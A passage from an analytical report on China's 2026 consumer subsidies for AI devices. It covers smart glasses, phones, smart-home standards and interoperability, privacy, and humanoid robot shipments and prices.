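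Both are right, because "smart glasses" covers several different products. Some are little more than headphones in a frame. Others add a camera so an AI model can describe or translate what the wearer is looking at. Augmented reality (AR) glasses put text or images in front of the eyes, and virtual reality (VR) headsets block out the room. The unit numbers for each type below are calculated from IDC's totals, shares and growth rates, so they are approximate.

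| Type of device, China, second quarter of 2026 | Units shipped | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 148,000 | −64% |
| Audio with camera | 184,000 | +81% |
| AR and similar glasses | 256,000 | +123% |
| VR and mixed reality headsets | 23,000 | −34% |
| All | 611,000 | −8% |

Without the audio-only glasses and the headsets, about 440,000 units remain, roughly twice as many as a year earlier and close to the 110 percent increase the ministry reported. The ministry probably counted something like the remaining two types, and its figure is believable on that basis.

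Figures from a second research firm, CINNO, are less encouraging. Chinese consumers bought 240,000 AI and AR devices in the third quarter, only 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026). Growth had been 108 percent in the first quarter. CINNO attributed the slowdown to AI glasses without a screen, which made up 22 percent of sales, or about 53,000 pairs. Sales of self-contained AR glasses with a display still rose 116 percent.

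CINNO's figures are hard to reconcile with the ministry's. Growth of 108 percent in one quarter and 10 percent in another cannot average 110 percent over nine months unless growth in the quarter between them was extraordinarily high, so CINNO and the ministry presumably count different products or shops. CINNO's second-quarter count of around 231,000 is also just over half of IDC's 440,000. Some of that gap could be glasses that makers had shipped but shops had not yet sold.

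On either count, glasses are a tiny part of the subsidy scheme. Chinese consumers bought 79.1 million digital and smart products under the trade-in programme in the first half of 2026. Even if glasses sales in those six months were double IDC's second-quarter figure and every pair was subsidised, glasses would make up about 1.5 percent of those purchases. The volumes are also low if early sales are meant to let makers spread their development costs. At CINNO's third-quarter rate, Chinese consumers would take nearly six months to buy 100,000 pairs of screenless AI glasses from all makers combined.

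### Phones, computers and the price of memory

Most of the device money goes to phones, and their sales look strong. In the first ten months of 2026, retail sales rose 16.5 percent for communications equipment, more than 70 percent for wearable smart devices, and 6 percent for cultural and office goods, which include computers, according to Xinhua's *China's consumer market continues expansion, services gain traction* (2026).

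These figures are in yuan, so they rise when prices rise, and prices did rise, partly because of memory chips. TrendForce's *China Maintains 2026 Device Trade-in* (2026) noted on 1 January, the day the new rules took effect, that memory costs were starting to push up device prices. By the second quarter IDC was writing of a memory crisis. Worldwide phone shipments fell 6.7 percent that quarter and PC shipments fell 4.9 percent, according to headlines carried alongside the main story in 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026). Demand from subsidised Chinese buyers may have held up better, but the 16.5 percent increase does not show that 16.5 percent more phones were sold.

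AI makes the memory problem worse because a phone that runs its own model has to hold that model in memory. A model with ten billion parameters takes up about five gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and the phone needs memory for everything else as well. The AI phones that the June document promotes are therefore more exposed to high memory prices than ordinary phones.

Whether the subsidy makes up for this depends on what one compares it with. Compared with no subsidy, 500 yuan cancels a price rise from 4,500 to 5,000 yuan, which is 11 percent. Compared with 2025 it cancels almost nothing, because phones had the same rate and the same cap then. Three cases show what a price rise does to a buyer who had the subsidy in both years:

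- A phone goes from 3,000 to 3,300 yuan. The subsidy grows from 450 to 495 yuan, so the buyer pays 255 yuan more.
- A phone goes from 4,500 to 4,800 yuan. The subsidy is already at its cap, so the buyer pays the whole 300 yuan.
- A phone goes from 5,900 to 6,100 yuan. It is now above the price ceiling and loses the subsidy, so a rise of 200 yuan costs the buyer 700.

In the last case, makers have a strong reason to keep a phone's price at 5,999 yuan, perhaps by including less memory. If they do cut memory, the price ceiling may slightly hold back the on-device AI that the ministries want.

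### AI features or discounts?

Sales totals cannot show whether people buy these devices for the AI or for the discount, partly because AI is becoming standard. CAICT cites forecasts by the research firm Canalys that 34 percent of phones and more than 40 percent of PCs worldwide would count as AI devices in 2025. Someone replacing a cracked phone may therefore get AI features they weren't looking for.

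Glasses are a better test, because the discount was much the same for every type but sales differed. Shanxi's rules explicitly cover VR headsets, yet shipments of VR headsets in China fell by a third while shipments of AR glasses more than doubled. If the discount were the main attraction, it should have helped both. IDC attributes much of the growth in AR to light glasses built mainly around AI functions, so buyers seem to care a good deal about what the glasses do. The comparison is imperfect because makers also launched new models and changed prices, and it doesn't show how many AR glasses would have sold at full price.

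Ye Qingqing, an analyst at IDC China, concluded that buyers of smart glasses remain cautious despite subsidies and promotions, and that the market will keep growing only if the user experience, content and practical uses improve. Guangming Daily's report from shops in Beijing suggests the same.

For familiar products, the discount seems to matter more, at least for when people buy. 王, 谢 and 李 (2026), reporting for Xinhua, met a buyer in Chongqing named Li Sisi whose tablet was four years old. She said she could have replaced it or kept it. The new one cost 4,399 yuan, but the shop gave her 600 yuan for the old tablet and the state paid 500, so she paid 3,299 and decided that was a good deal. She didn't mention AI. One shopper proves very little, but the dispute about these subsidies is mainly about purchases like hers, which the buyer could have put off.

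### Do the subsidies create additional spending?

According to official figures, sales under the trade-in programme reached 1.1 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, and consumers used it 150 million times. *China renews subsidies for equipment upgrades and consumer goods trade-ins* (Tao, 2026) puts the official sales total for 2024 and 2025 at 3.92 trillion yuan.

Total retail sales rose only 1.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 37 trillion yuan, an increase of about 0.4 trillion. Subsidised sales in the first six months alone were almost three times that increase.

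There is no contradiction here, because the 1.1 trillion counts everything people bought with a subsidy. Additional spending is only the part that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose 100 people each buy a 3,000-yuan phone with the subsidy. Perhaps 60 of them had broken phones and would have bought one that month anyway. Another 25 would have waited until next year, and 10 have given up a weekend trip to afford it. Only 5 have spent money they would otherwise have saved. The official count is 300,000 yuan of sales, the additional spending is 15,000 yuan, and the state has paid out 45,000. (These proportions are invented. The true ones could be much better or worse.)

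In this example, the subsidy may still slightly increase other spending, as the government wants. The 60 people with broken phones have each saved 450 yuan and may spend some of it on something else. If they spend it at a restaurant, the retail statistics will include that spending but won't show its connection to the phone subsidy.

According to official figures, the programme used about 450 billion yuan of bonds over 2024 and 2025, or 11.5 percent of the 3.92 trillion yuan of sales. If more than roughly one yuan in nine of those sales would not have been spent without the subsidies, the programme created more spending than it cost. If the share was lower, the state could have done about as well by giving people the money, provided they spent it.

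#### Evidence from an American scheme

The best evidence on schemes like this comes from an American car subsidy. In the summer of 2009, the government's "Cash for Clunkers" programme paid people 3,500 or 4,500 dollars to scrap an old car and buy a more efficient new one. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2012) compared cities that had many eligible old cars with cities that had few. Sales rose more in the cities with many, and Mian and Sufi estimated that the scheme caused about 370,000 additional purchases in July and August. But sales in those cities then fell behind sales in the others, and by March 2010 nearly the whole gain had gone, because most buyers had only moved their purchase forward by a few months.

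*Cash for Corollas* (2017), by Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West, used a different method. It compared households whose old cars were just inefficient enough to qualify with households whose cars were slightly too efficient. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any difference in what they bought was probably due to the scheme. The extra sales again disappeared within months. Total spending on new cars fell because the efficiency rules steered people towards smaller, cheaper models.

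China's 6,000-yuan ceiling could have a similar effect. Someone planning to buy a 6,500-yuan phone might choose a 5,900-yuan one to get the subsidy. The official figure for subsidised sales would then rise by 5,900 yuan, while retail sales would fall by 600 yuan.

The comparison has limits. The American scheme lasted two months and ended abruptly, whereas China's is in its third year and has changed its rules each year. People also replace phones more often than cars, and a subsidy that made everyone replace a phone every three years instead of four would raise sales for as long as the subsidy lasted. First-time buyers of AI glasses have no old pair to replace, so they don't bring their purchases forward in quite the same way.

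#### Signs of borrowed demand in China

The evidence on China's own scheme is mostly sales patterns and economists' judgement. Yuan Haixia, who heads the research institute of the credit rating agency China Chengxin International, thinks the earlier rounds brought forward some purchases that people would have made later. She suggests, among other things, extending support from goods to services and adding cash payments and help with childcare and jobs.

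The autumn figures fit that view. Retail sales grew only 0.4 percent in October, against an average forecast of 0.9 percent. *China's Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4%, Missing Forecasts* (Yu, 2026) attributes part of the weakness to earlier purchases. Car sales fell 21.4 percent after the government changed both the trade-in rules for cars and the purchase tax on electric ones. Excluding cars, retail sales grew 2.5 percent. The drop in car sales is consistent with subsidies having brought purchases forward, although the tax change alone could also have caused a large drop.

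Unlike car sales, phone sales have not fallen. Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026) reports that sales of communications equipment rose 6.5 percent in October, nearly two years after phones joined the programme. If the subsidy had only brought purchases forward, sales would probably have started to fall by now. However, the subsidy is still in place, and higher prices may be hiding a fall in the number of phones sold. Growth slowed sharply from September, when new models and price rises had lifted sales, so October may also have been a pause after a busy month.

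Wang Guanhua, a spokesperson for the statistics bureau, credited this year's consumption policies when she reported that consumption had contributed 46.7 percent of economic growth in the first three quarters, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales strengthen in first three quarters as consumption upgrading continues* (2026). The figure includes spending on services and by the government as well as purchases of goods, so it is weak evidence of what phone discounts achieved. Over the same period, retail sales of services grew 5 percent and sales of goods 1 percent. The state gave its heaviest subsidies to goods, the slower-growing category, though goods sales might have been weaker still without them.

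Another defence of the subsidies does not depend on additional spending. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, told 科技日报 that the 2026 subsidies were cultivating a future market as well as replacing old goods. This is the same argument as the one for selling early, and it suits glasses much better than phones. Phones, tablets and watches take nearly all of the device money, so the argument applies to only a small part of it.

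### Incomes, and the July plan

Critics mainly object that the subsidies do not ease worries about income. A household that saves in case of illness has little reason to stop when a tablet becomes 500 yuan cheaper.

After the October figures, statistics bureau spokesperson Fu Linghui said that people's capacity and willingness to consume needed strengthening, which partly supports the critics. Fu also said that supply could not yet fully meet the demand for better products, which is in line with the June document. Strong growth in services complicates both sides' case, since households that will pay for travel and sport are evidently not too worried to spend at all.

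The critics' alternative, better pensions or health insurance, would also cost many times as much as the subsidies every year. The 250 billion yuan for 2026 comes to about 180 yuan for each of China's 1.4 billion people. Handing it out as cash would be fairer to people who don't need a new phone, but it would hardly change anyone's sense of security.

The government responded with its July consumption plan for 2026 to 2030. Tan describes measures to expand childcare, care for older people and health services, besides the promises on incomes and the safety net. Many of the other measures are on the supply side, such as longer museum opening hours, boutique hotels and night-time tourism.

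The plan answers Yuan's call to look beyond goods, and it addresses the causes of weak spending better than anything in measure 14. Its weakness is that it works slowly. A shop can take 500 yuan off a phone immediately, but workers will save less for old age only after some years of believing they will get a pension. Retail growth was no better in October than in August, but four months is too short a time to judge such a plan.

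The loan interest subsidy and Chongqing's local subsidies are both due to end on 31 December 2026. The finance ministry and its partners may extend the loan policy, depending on its results. They could learn more about those results by letting the subsidy lapse for one product in a few provinces and seeing whether people kept buying it.

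## Smart appliances and connected homes

Nearly every Chinese household owns a refrigerator and a washing machine, so manufacturers depend on people replacing appliances that often still work. The ministries hope that smart features will give people a reason to do so. A CCTV report, *让AI走进千家万户 17项举措推进“人工智能+消费”发展* (丁 and 宋, 2026), uses the phrase "from functional to intelligent", which recalls the change from keypad phones to smartphones that most Chinese adults remember. Chinese speakers call the two "function phones" and "intelligent phones".

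Smart appliances are a somewhat smaller advance than the comparison with smartphones suggests. Smartphones replaced keypad phones because they could do things the older phones could not, whereas a smart refrigerator is still used mainly to keep food cold.

### One air conditioner at three stages

The simplest air conditioner follows a fixed programme. Its thermostat turns on the compressor whenever the room gets warmer than the temperature the owner has set, such as 26°C. The machine responds only to temperature, so it cools the room even when nobody is there.

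At the second stage, the appliance is connected. Xinhua's *China's smart home consumption push moves beyond individual devices* (2026) describes Zhu Chengyi and Li Lan, a couple in their seventies in Nanning, who used the trade-in programme to replace a ten-year-old air conditioner. The new one responds to voice commands and an app, so their daughter can adjust it from another province. This is convenient for a family with elderly parents, but a person still makes every decision. Owners can also write rules, such as one that switches the machine off when their phone leaves the neighbourhood.

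At the third stage, a model learns from past days and acts before anyone asks. Suppose the owner usually gets home at 18:30 and likes the room at 26°C, and the air conditioner has typically cooled it by one degree every six minutes. If the room is at 31°C, cooling it will take half an hour, so the air conditioner starts at 18:00. If the room is at 28°C, it starts at 18:18. If the owner's phone is still at the office, it waits. A timer could start the air conditioner at 18:00 but couldn't adjust for a milder day or a late return.

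Most connected appliances on sale in 2026 seem to be at the second stage, though some are advertised as third-stage. Legal Daily's *智能家居规范发展需“标准+法律”双轨并进* (2026), an investigation published in November, quotes a Mr Liu in Hunan who expected "self-learning" devices to pick up his habits, but some of them mostly followed rules he had to set in advance. When he replaced his router, all the links between his devices stopped working, and he spent several days setting them up again.

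Official complaint records support this. According to market regulator figures in Legal Daily, consumers filed 152,000 complaints and reports about smart devices in 2025, up 26.6 percent, and 29,000 of them concerned smart homes. Consumers often complained that products sold as smart offered only an internet connection or simple remote control. The appliance industry's association listed a shift from "passive response to proactive intelligence" among its trends for 2026, which suggests that its members had not yet completed the shift.

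Robot vacuum cleaners are further along, since many of them map a home and plan their own routes. Language models are also making second-stage appliances easier to use, such as an air conditioner that responds to "it's stuffy in here" instead of requiring an exact command. But the air conditioner still acts only when told to, and a better language model would not have solved Mr Liu's router problem.

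### What a grade tests

Household appliances already had grades of intelligence when the eight bodies called for them in June. Two national standards took effect on 1 May 2026, and *市场监管总局批准发布2项智能家电国家标准* (王, 2025) explains what they cover.

The first grades an appliance from L1 to L5. Testers score its data management, interaction with people, control functions and maintenance functions, and the overall score decides the grade. Makers must also state what each smart function does, how the appliance connects to a network and what security risks it carries. An overall score is easy to read but can hide differences between appliances. Two refrigerators might both reach L3, one because it manages food well and the other because it diagnoses its own faults well.

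The second standard deals with results in nine kinds of use, including health and energy management. For managing the indoor environment it sets these limits, among others:

- The temperature may vary by no more than 2°C either way.
- An air purifier must deliver at least 90 percent of its rated output of clean air.
- Automatic lighting must adjust correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

These are more useful to a buyer than a grade because they describe something a person can notice. They are not very demanding, though. A good ordinary thermostat can hold a room within 2°C without AI, and lights that adjust themselves ten times in an evening can get it wrong twice and still pass. In a commentary on the standards, 环球网 complained of sensors that turn on the lights at any small noise and refrigerator screens that mostly show advertisements. The lighting limit might prevent the first problem,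 but it is less clear that either standard would prevent the second.

Both standards also carry the code GB/T, meaning they are recommended national standards rather than compulsory ones. People in the industry told Legal Daily that the standards still need to be turned into advice ordinary shoppers can follow.

More tests are planned. A standards roadmap that the China Household Electric Appliance Research Institute presented in March 2026 has a separate branch for results that users can feel. According to a summary in 证券时报, it also provides for checks on "hallucination", in which a language model presents false information as fact. Such errors could be harmful in a kitchen, where a refrigerator's assistant might tell someone that week-old chicken is safe to eat. The international engineering association IEEE (2025) has published its own standard for grading the intelligence of smart home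 devices.

### Why brands do not work together

A home with Midea air conditioning, another company's lamps and a third company's door lock usually has three apps and three accounts. Each company's devices also use its own protocol, the set of rules by which machines exchange messages. The lock may detect that someone has come home, but it can't pass that information to the air conditioner unless the two companies have arranged it.

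Companies can make their products work together through one-to-one arrangements. Midea's appliances already respond to the voice assistants on Apple, Huawei, Honor and Vivo phones, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Mandate Smart-Home Interoperability* (2026). But twenty brands would need 190 such arrangements to cover every pair, whereas with a common standard each brand has to do the work only once.

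The big platforms have little commercial reason to support a common standard. A family whose lights, lock and speaker all run on one company's app will probably buy its next appliance from the same company. *普及智能家居重在互联互通* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that the market will not produce a common standard quickly enough because the leading platforms benefit from locking customers in. It cites a 2025 survey by Jiangsu's consumer protection committee in which nearly 60 percent of consumers had had trouble connecting devices.

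Voluntary standards have not solved the interoperability problem. Caixin lists one from an industry group in 2021, an industry standard in 2024 and a recommended national standard that took effect in February 2026. The industry ministry proposed in March to make interoperability compulsory, when it was too early to judge the national standard's effect.

Installers give another reason, which no protocol will fix. Mr Qi, who runs a smart home studio in Nanjing, told Legal Daily that many devices from different brands can already be linked, but each link makes the supplier responsible for one more thing that may go wrong, so many suppliers leave their customers with several apps. Mr Ning, who trains installers in Chengdu, said some installers deliver a simpler system than the products allow, without saying so, because complicated automation takes longer to set up and brings more repair calls.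 A compulsory standard should help by making links cheaper to build and less likely to break, but it would not settle which company has to send a technician when the lock and the air conditioner stop working together.

### The compulsory standards and Matter

The industry ministry's proposal has five parts, which SESEC's *China Proposes Five Mandatory National Standards for Smart Home Interconnection* describes for European companies. The last column uses an air conditioner as an example for each part.

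| Part | Subject | For an air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the home network | How other equipment finds it, checks its identity, controls it and updates it |
| 2 | Test methods | How a laboratory checks that Part 1 works |
| 3 | Common instructions | One way of writing "set to 26°C" for all brands |
| 4 | "Thing model" | A file listing what the machine can do, such as cool, heat and dry |
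| 5 | Security | Protection of messages, stored data, software updates and privacy |

The common instructions in Part 3 are of little use if the sender doesn't know whether a machine can carry them out. A platform can get that information from the file in Part 4, which shows, for example, that an air conditioner can heat as well as cool.

Manufacturers do not have to comply with the draft standards yet. 新浪家居's *从“多个App”到“一个入口”* (2026), a text supplied by a company, reports that companies brought their products to Midea's innovation centre in Foshan on 25 and 26 November 2026 for the first nationwide joint test. Xinhua reported from the same event that the drafts were complete and testing was under way. CAICT, one of the three drafting bodies, leads the working group and plans to offer open-source code and test kits so that small companies can comply cheaply. Neither account gives a date for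 the standards to take effect.

The obvious foreign comparison is Matter, a standard that Amazon, Google, Apple and Samsung developed between 2019 and 2022 with an industry body, the Connectivity Standards Alliance. Matter also lets devices from rival brands work together, but companies choose whether to adopt it, and it is not an official international standard like those of the ISO or IEC. SESEC notes that the ISO, the IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency have no standard specifically for connecting smart home devices over a local internet-protocol network. Chinese officials therefore had no official international standard to adopt, although they could have built on Matter.

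It is still unclear how compatible the Chinese standards will be with Matter. Economic Daily has called for compatibility and for each system to recognize the other's certificates. European companies in China have asked to be allowed to use "bridges" (devices or software that translate between two systems) and to help draft the standards. Without compatibility, a factory that sells lamps in both Shanghai and Stuttgart may need two versions of its software and two sets of tests. That would hurt Chinese exporters as well as foreign firms, since China makes about 70 percent of the world's appliances, according to Caixin.

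China is also working through official standards bodies. CCTV's *事关智能锁和养老机器人 我国智能家居国际标准化建设提速* (2026) reports on a Chinese-led international standard for connecting smart locks through the cloud (a company's remote servers). China's market regulator plans to propose more international standards for appliances, lighting and devices for older people.

Measure 1 of the June document calls for products that link "people, vehicles and homes", so that a car could, for example, turn on the heating at home when its driver is twenty minutes away. 证券时报's *智能家居互联互通联合工作组第23次会议召开 多项车家互联和蜂窝互联标准将立项* reports that this summer a joint group of appliance and telecommunications experts reviewed three applications to begin drafting car-to-home standards.

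### The action plan of September 2026

On 14 September the Ministry of Commerce and seven other departments issued an action plan for smart homes, the most concrete follow-up to the June document so far. The table summarizes the ministry's text.

| No. | Subject | What the departments want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply | More research; showrooms and model homes; larger renovation companies; products based on Chinese open-source operating systems |
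| 2 | Standards | Better grading; compulsory interoperability; basic smart products in new furnished homes |
| 3 | Purchases | Local subsidies, including support for whole-home systems |
| 4 | Older people | Health monitors, care products and household robots; simpler controls; recognition of dialects |
| 5 | Recycling | More collection points; delivery of new goods combined with removal of old ones |
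| 6 | Neighbourhoods | Local stations for repairs, storage and exchange |
| 7 | Finance | More consumer lending, with use of the loan interest subsidy |

According to the Ministry of Commerce's explanation, the finance ministry and the market regulator signed this plan, though neither had signed the June measures. The natural resources ministry also signed, probably because recycling points need land.

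Some of the wording is also firmer. In June the ministries said only that they would "study" adding smart home equipment to the guide for good housing. In September they said they would specify which basic smart products a new, fully furnished home should have. If this becomes a building requirement, sales will reliably rise, but they will be little evidence of demand because developers will have to buy the equipment whether or not the eventual residents want it.

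The plan calls for domestic open-source operating systems, whose code any company may use and change. Xiao Hongwei of the State Information Center told China News Service that a shared foundation under China's own control would make it easier to adapt different brands to one another. The plan doesn't name a system, though OpenHarmony, which grew out of code from Huawei, is an obvious candidate. A shared operating system helps with interoperability but doesn't guarantee it, because companies can still build closed apps on it. It also isn't strictly necessary, since devices with different systems can follow the same protocol. The measure is therefore probably as much about independence from foreign software as about interoperability.

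#### Paying for a whole home

A whole-home system controls lighting, curtains, heating, security and appliances together. China Daily's *Smart home upgrades seen spurring consumption* (2026) quotes Liang Zhenpeng, an independent electronics analyst, who says the cost of equipping an entire home has deterred ordinary households. Liang expects subsidies and cheaper loans to encourage larger purchases.

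The local rules from before the plan fit such purchases badly. They subsidise single items from short lists, mostly with the usual 15 percent discount and 1,500-yuan cap:

| Place | Products on the 2026 smart home list |
|---|---|
| Chongqing | Walking aids, hearing aids, home oxygen machines, cleaning robots, smart toilets |
| Fujian (draft) | Smart toilets, exercise machines, massage chairs, cleaning robots, ventilators |
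| Shenzhen | Smart beds, mobility aids, displays, cleaning robots, digital cameras, smart toilets |

The lists come from 重庆市商务委员会 (2026), a draft by Fujian's commerce department and a Shenzhen notice summarised by 证券时报. None of them includes lamps, switches, curtain motors, sensors or control panels, which make up most of a whole-home system, although Fujian's does include treadmills.

If, to use invented prices, a family in Fujian spent 4,000 yuan on a cleaning robot and 16,000 yuan on lighting, curtains and controls, it would get 600 yuan back under the draft rules, or 3 percent of the total. If the province treated the whole package as one item with the usual cap, the family would get 1,500 yuan, or 7.5 percent. To substantially help whole-home purchases, provinces would have to raise the cap as well as lengthen the list. The September plan does not specify a new sum for this.

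### Who is buying, and what they use

Companies shipped about 279 million smart home devices in China in 2025, according to Economic Daily. China Daily cites an IDC forecast of 300 million for 2026, an increase of 8.8 percent, and an estimate by the consultancy iResearch that the smart home market may exceed 800 billion yuan. Shipment figures count a light bulb and a refrigerator as one device each, so they don't show how many homes have a working system.

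Suning, a large electronics chain, said that its sales of AI-equipped appliances rose more than 40 percent in the first week of October, according to China Daily's *AI products fuel spending during National Day holiday* (2026). The figure covers one company during one holiday week, and visits to its flagship stores rose 50 percent that week, so bigger crowds may explain part of the increase. As with phones, sales of AI models can also rise simply because makers add AI to more of their products.

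The trade-in programme explains data for the wider market at least as well as a rush for AI does. Overall sales of household appliances fell sharply in April. Yet sales of highly energy-efficient ones among larger businesses grew more than 25 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to China Daily's September report. The programme favours efficient models, some of which presumably also have AI functions. Xinhua reports that people bought 63.27 million appliances through the programme in the first half of the year, but the figure does not separate smart appliances from ordinary ones.

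There is little evidence of how people use these devices, and most of it is anecdotal. Several people told Legal Daily that they regularly use only a few functions, such as lights that come on at the door, power that switches off when they leave and a message when the washing is done. Mr Ning said that most families with colour-changing lamps settle on one or two settings. Mr Liu gave up on voice control because it often failed in a noisy room.

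A smart home that is convenient for one person can be a nuisance for the rest of the household. Mr Wang, a programmer in Hangzhou, installed most of his home's devices himself and enjoys the automation, but the older people and children who use the system find it inconvenient. He said that a home can stop working when the one person who understands it is too busy to fix it. The September plan's repair stations could help if they employ people who know more than one brand. Legal Daily found that many installers used to sell lamps or work as electricians, and that the industry has no common certificate of competence.

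People seem to want a few smart-home functions that work every time, and second-stage products can already provide most of them.

### What a home records

Third-stage appliances need much more data about their owners. The air conditioner that starts at 18:00 has to store the times people come and go. Door locks hold fingerprints or faces, cameras hold pictures of family life, and health monitors hold medical data.

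Some projects combine many of these. The Shenzhen municipal government's list of whole-home pilots for 2026 includes 75 finished apartments for older people, equipped with smart mattresses, vital-sign monitors and radar that detects people without taking pictures. The project also has AI cameras that capture images and raise an alarm when something seems wrong. For someone who might fall at night, this could be worth a considerable loss of privacy, though that person should be the one to decide.

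Where the data go depends on the system's design. When the daughter in Guangdong changes the temperature in Nanning, her command crosses the internet, normally through servers belonging to the maker or a platform. A lamp and a motion sensor in the same room can exchange messages within the home. Another Shenzhen pilot, still under construction, will equip 509 homes with systems that keep working locally when the internet is down. The compulsory standards could make local operation more common, because Part 1 concerns connections inside the home. The privacy rules in Part 5 will partly determine whether makers may still copy the same data to their own servers.

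Economic Daily warns that interoperability may let an attacker who breaks into one linked device control the others, and that data moving between platforms has more chances to leak. A poorly secured lamp does little harm alone, but it could give an attacker a way to unlock the front door if the same system controls both. Part 5 would set a compulsory minimum security standard specifically for linked smart home products, which SESEC says China lacks, although it has several recommended standards for connected devices.

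Ge Youshan, a Beijing lawyer, told Legal Daily that fingerprints, faces, health data and camera footage of identifiable people mostly count as sensitive under China's existing Personal Information Protection Law. A company must get separate consent before handling such data, and must explain its purpose and methods, why it needs the data and how the handling affects the person.

The law is not well suited to shared homes, where one person usually installs the app and accepts the terms, but the camera also films grandparents, guests and the cleaner. The stricter rules may also not cover records that seem less sensitive, such as temperature settings, which can show when a home is empty.

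Another guide takes effect on 1 February 2027 and adds information security and privacy to the risks assessed in smart appliances. Until then, Ge advises buyers to find out what data a device collects, where the company stores it and who can access it. He also suggests asking which functions will still work if the company ends its online service.

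## Humanoid robots as consumer goods

Chinese companies make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but households buy very few of them. In an October 2026 article carried by China Daily, Xinhua reported that China had more than 140 humanoid robot developers in 2025 and shipped 14,400 units, 84.7 percent of the world total. Xinhua credited only "an industry research report", but the numbers match those in *2025年人形机器人市场研究报告* (2026), a market study by the trade newspaper China Electronics News, which takes its Chinese figures from the industry ministry.

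That study puts world shipments at about 17,000 robots, worth 2.88 billion yuan, or little more than 1 percent of the bond money in the 2026 trade-in programme. Other counts for 2025 differ by several thousand. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, while CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) gives IDC's figure as about 18,000. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that a third firm, Interact Analysis, put production, rather than shipments, at more than 20,000.

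### Shipments in 2026

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Three come from research firms: Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026); Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026); and IDC, in Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The two highest come from Chinese industry bodies, one reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and the other in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

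| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | World | TechRepublic |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | World | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | World | Gasgoo |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers | ChinaTechNews |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | China | Tao and Zhang |

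Different definitions of "humanoid" probably explain part of the gap. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, excludes two-armed robots on wheels from its humanoid total, while Counterpoint's ranking includes companies that make them.

The committee's figure of 40,000 is hard to believe. According to Counterpoint, the five largest makers shipped about 19,000 robots in total, and the fifth shipped only 650. The remaining makers would therefore have had to ship around 21,000, more than the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, combined. The committee may have counted small toy-like machines, or robots that had been built but not shipped.

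Sources agree that the market grew several times over in a year. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree's revenue, which also includes robot dogs, more than quadrupled in 2025 but grew only 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Its May prospectus for a Shanghai listing attributes the slowdown to a higher base, cooling excitement about the industry and tougher competition.

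### Who buys them

Counterpoint's breakdown by use leaves almost no room for households. Entertainment, research and the production of training data took more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guiding work took about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent, and warehouses and logistics 5 percent. At most 3 percent remains for everything else, or around 700 robots worldwide in six months. (Some people who bought a small robot for fun may be in the entertainment category, so the true number of household buyers could be higher.)

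Laboratories and schools provided 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* and Hernández Dalas's *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (2026). Hernández Dalas adds that demonstrations, displays and similar commercial uses brought in another 17.4 percent. In a related business called "data production", workers steer robots through tasks, such as putting boxes on a shelf, and developers use the recordings to train AI models. Many early customers are thus buying robots to find out how to make them useful. This is a reasonable way to start an industry, but these customers could stop buying if the research disappoints.

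Performances are the other large use. AgiBot's X2, which is about half the size of an adult, is popular with firms that rent out robots for shows in China. More than 300 of the company's robots have entertained visitors and given educational tours at a Chimelong theme park in Zhuhai since September. The company also has 100 robots guiding shoppers in ASDA supermarkets.

Factories buy fewer robots but give them more demanding work. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot's wheeled G2 tests tablets on a production line in Nanchang, where it has to keep pace with the rest of the factory. TechRepublic describes the year's growth as the point when factories put two-legged robots to work, but this seems to overstate factories' role if manufacturing and warehouses together take 18 percent of shipments.

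China Electronics News counted more than 50 robot orders in 2025, worth over 4.5 billion yuan, and reported that the large ones came mainly from companies and government bodies. Some were framework agreements that left the number of robots and the delivery dates open. The orders were worth more than one and a half times that year's world market, so a good part of their value was for robots not yet delivered. Interact Analysis estimates that only about a tenth of the robots made in 2025 went into real-world use, often in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or a business partner.

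### What an individual can buy

The table gives the makers' launch figures for three examples of Chinese models that have been offered to private buyers. Shop prices may now be lower.

| Model | Launch | Starting price | Height | Weight | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | May 2024 | 99,000 yuan | about 1.3 m | 35 kg | about 2 hours |
| Unitree R1 | July 2025 | 39,900 yuan | about 1.2 m | 25 kg | about 1 hour |
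| Noetix Bumi | October 2025 | 9,998 yuan | 94 cm | 12 kg | 1 to 2 hours |

Out of the box, the two Unitree robots walk, perform set movements and follow a remote control. A language model lets them hold a simple conversation. The basic G1 came without working fingers, and owners who wanted to write their own software had to buy a more expensive version. Bumi walks, dances and talks, and children can program it by dragging blocks on a screen. None of the three can tidy a kitchen. They are toys, teaching aids or hobby machines, and may satisfy people who want one of those.

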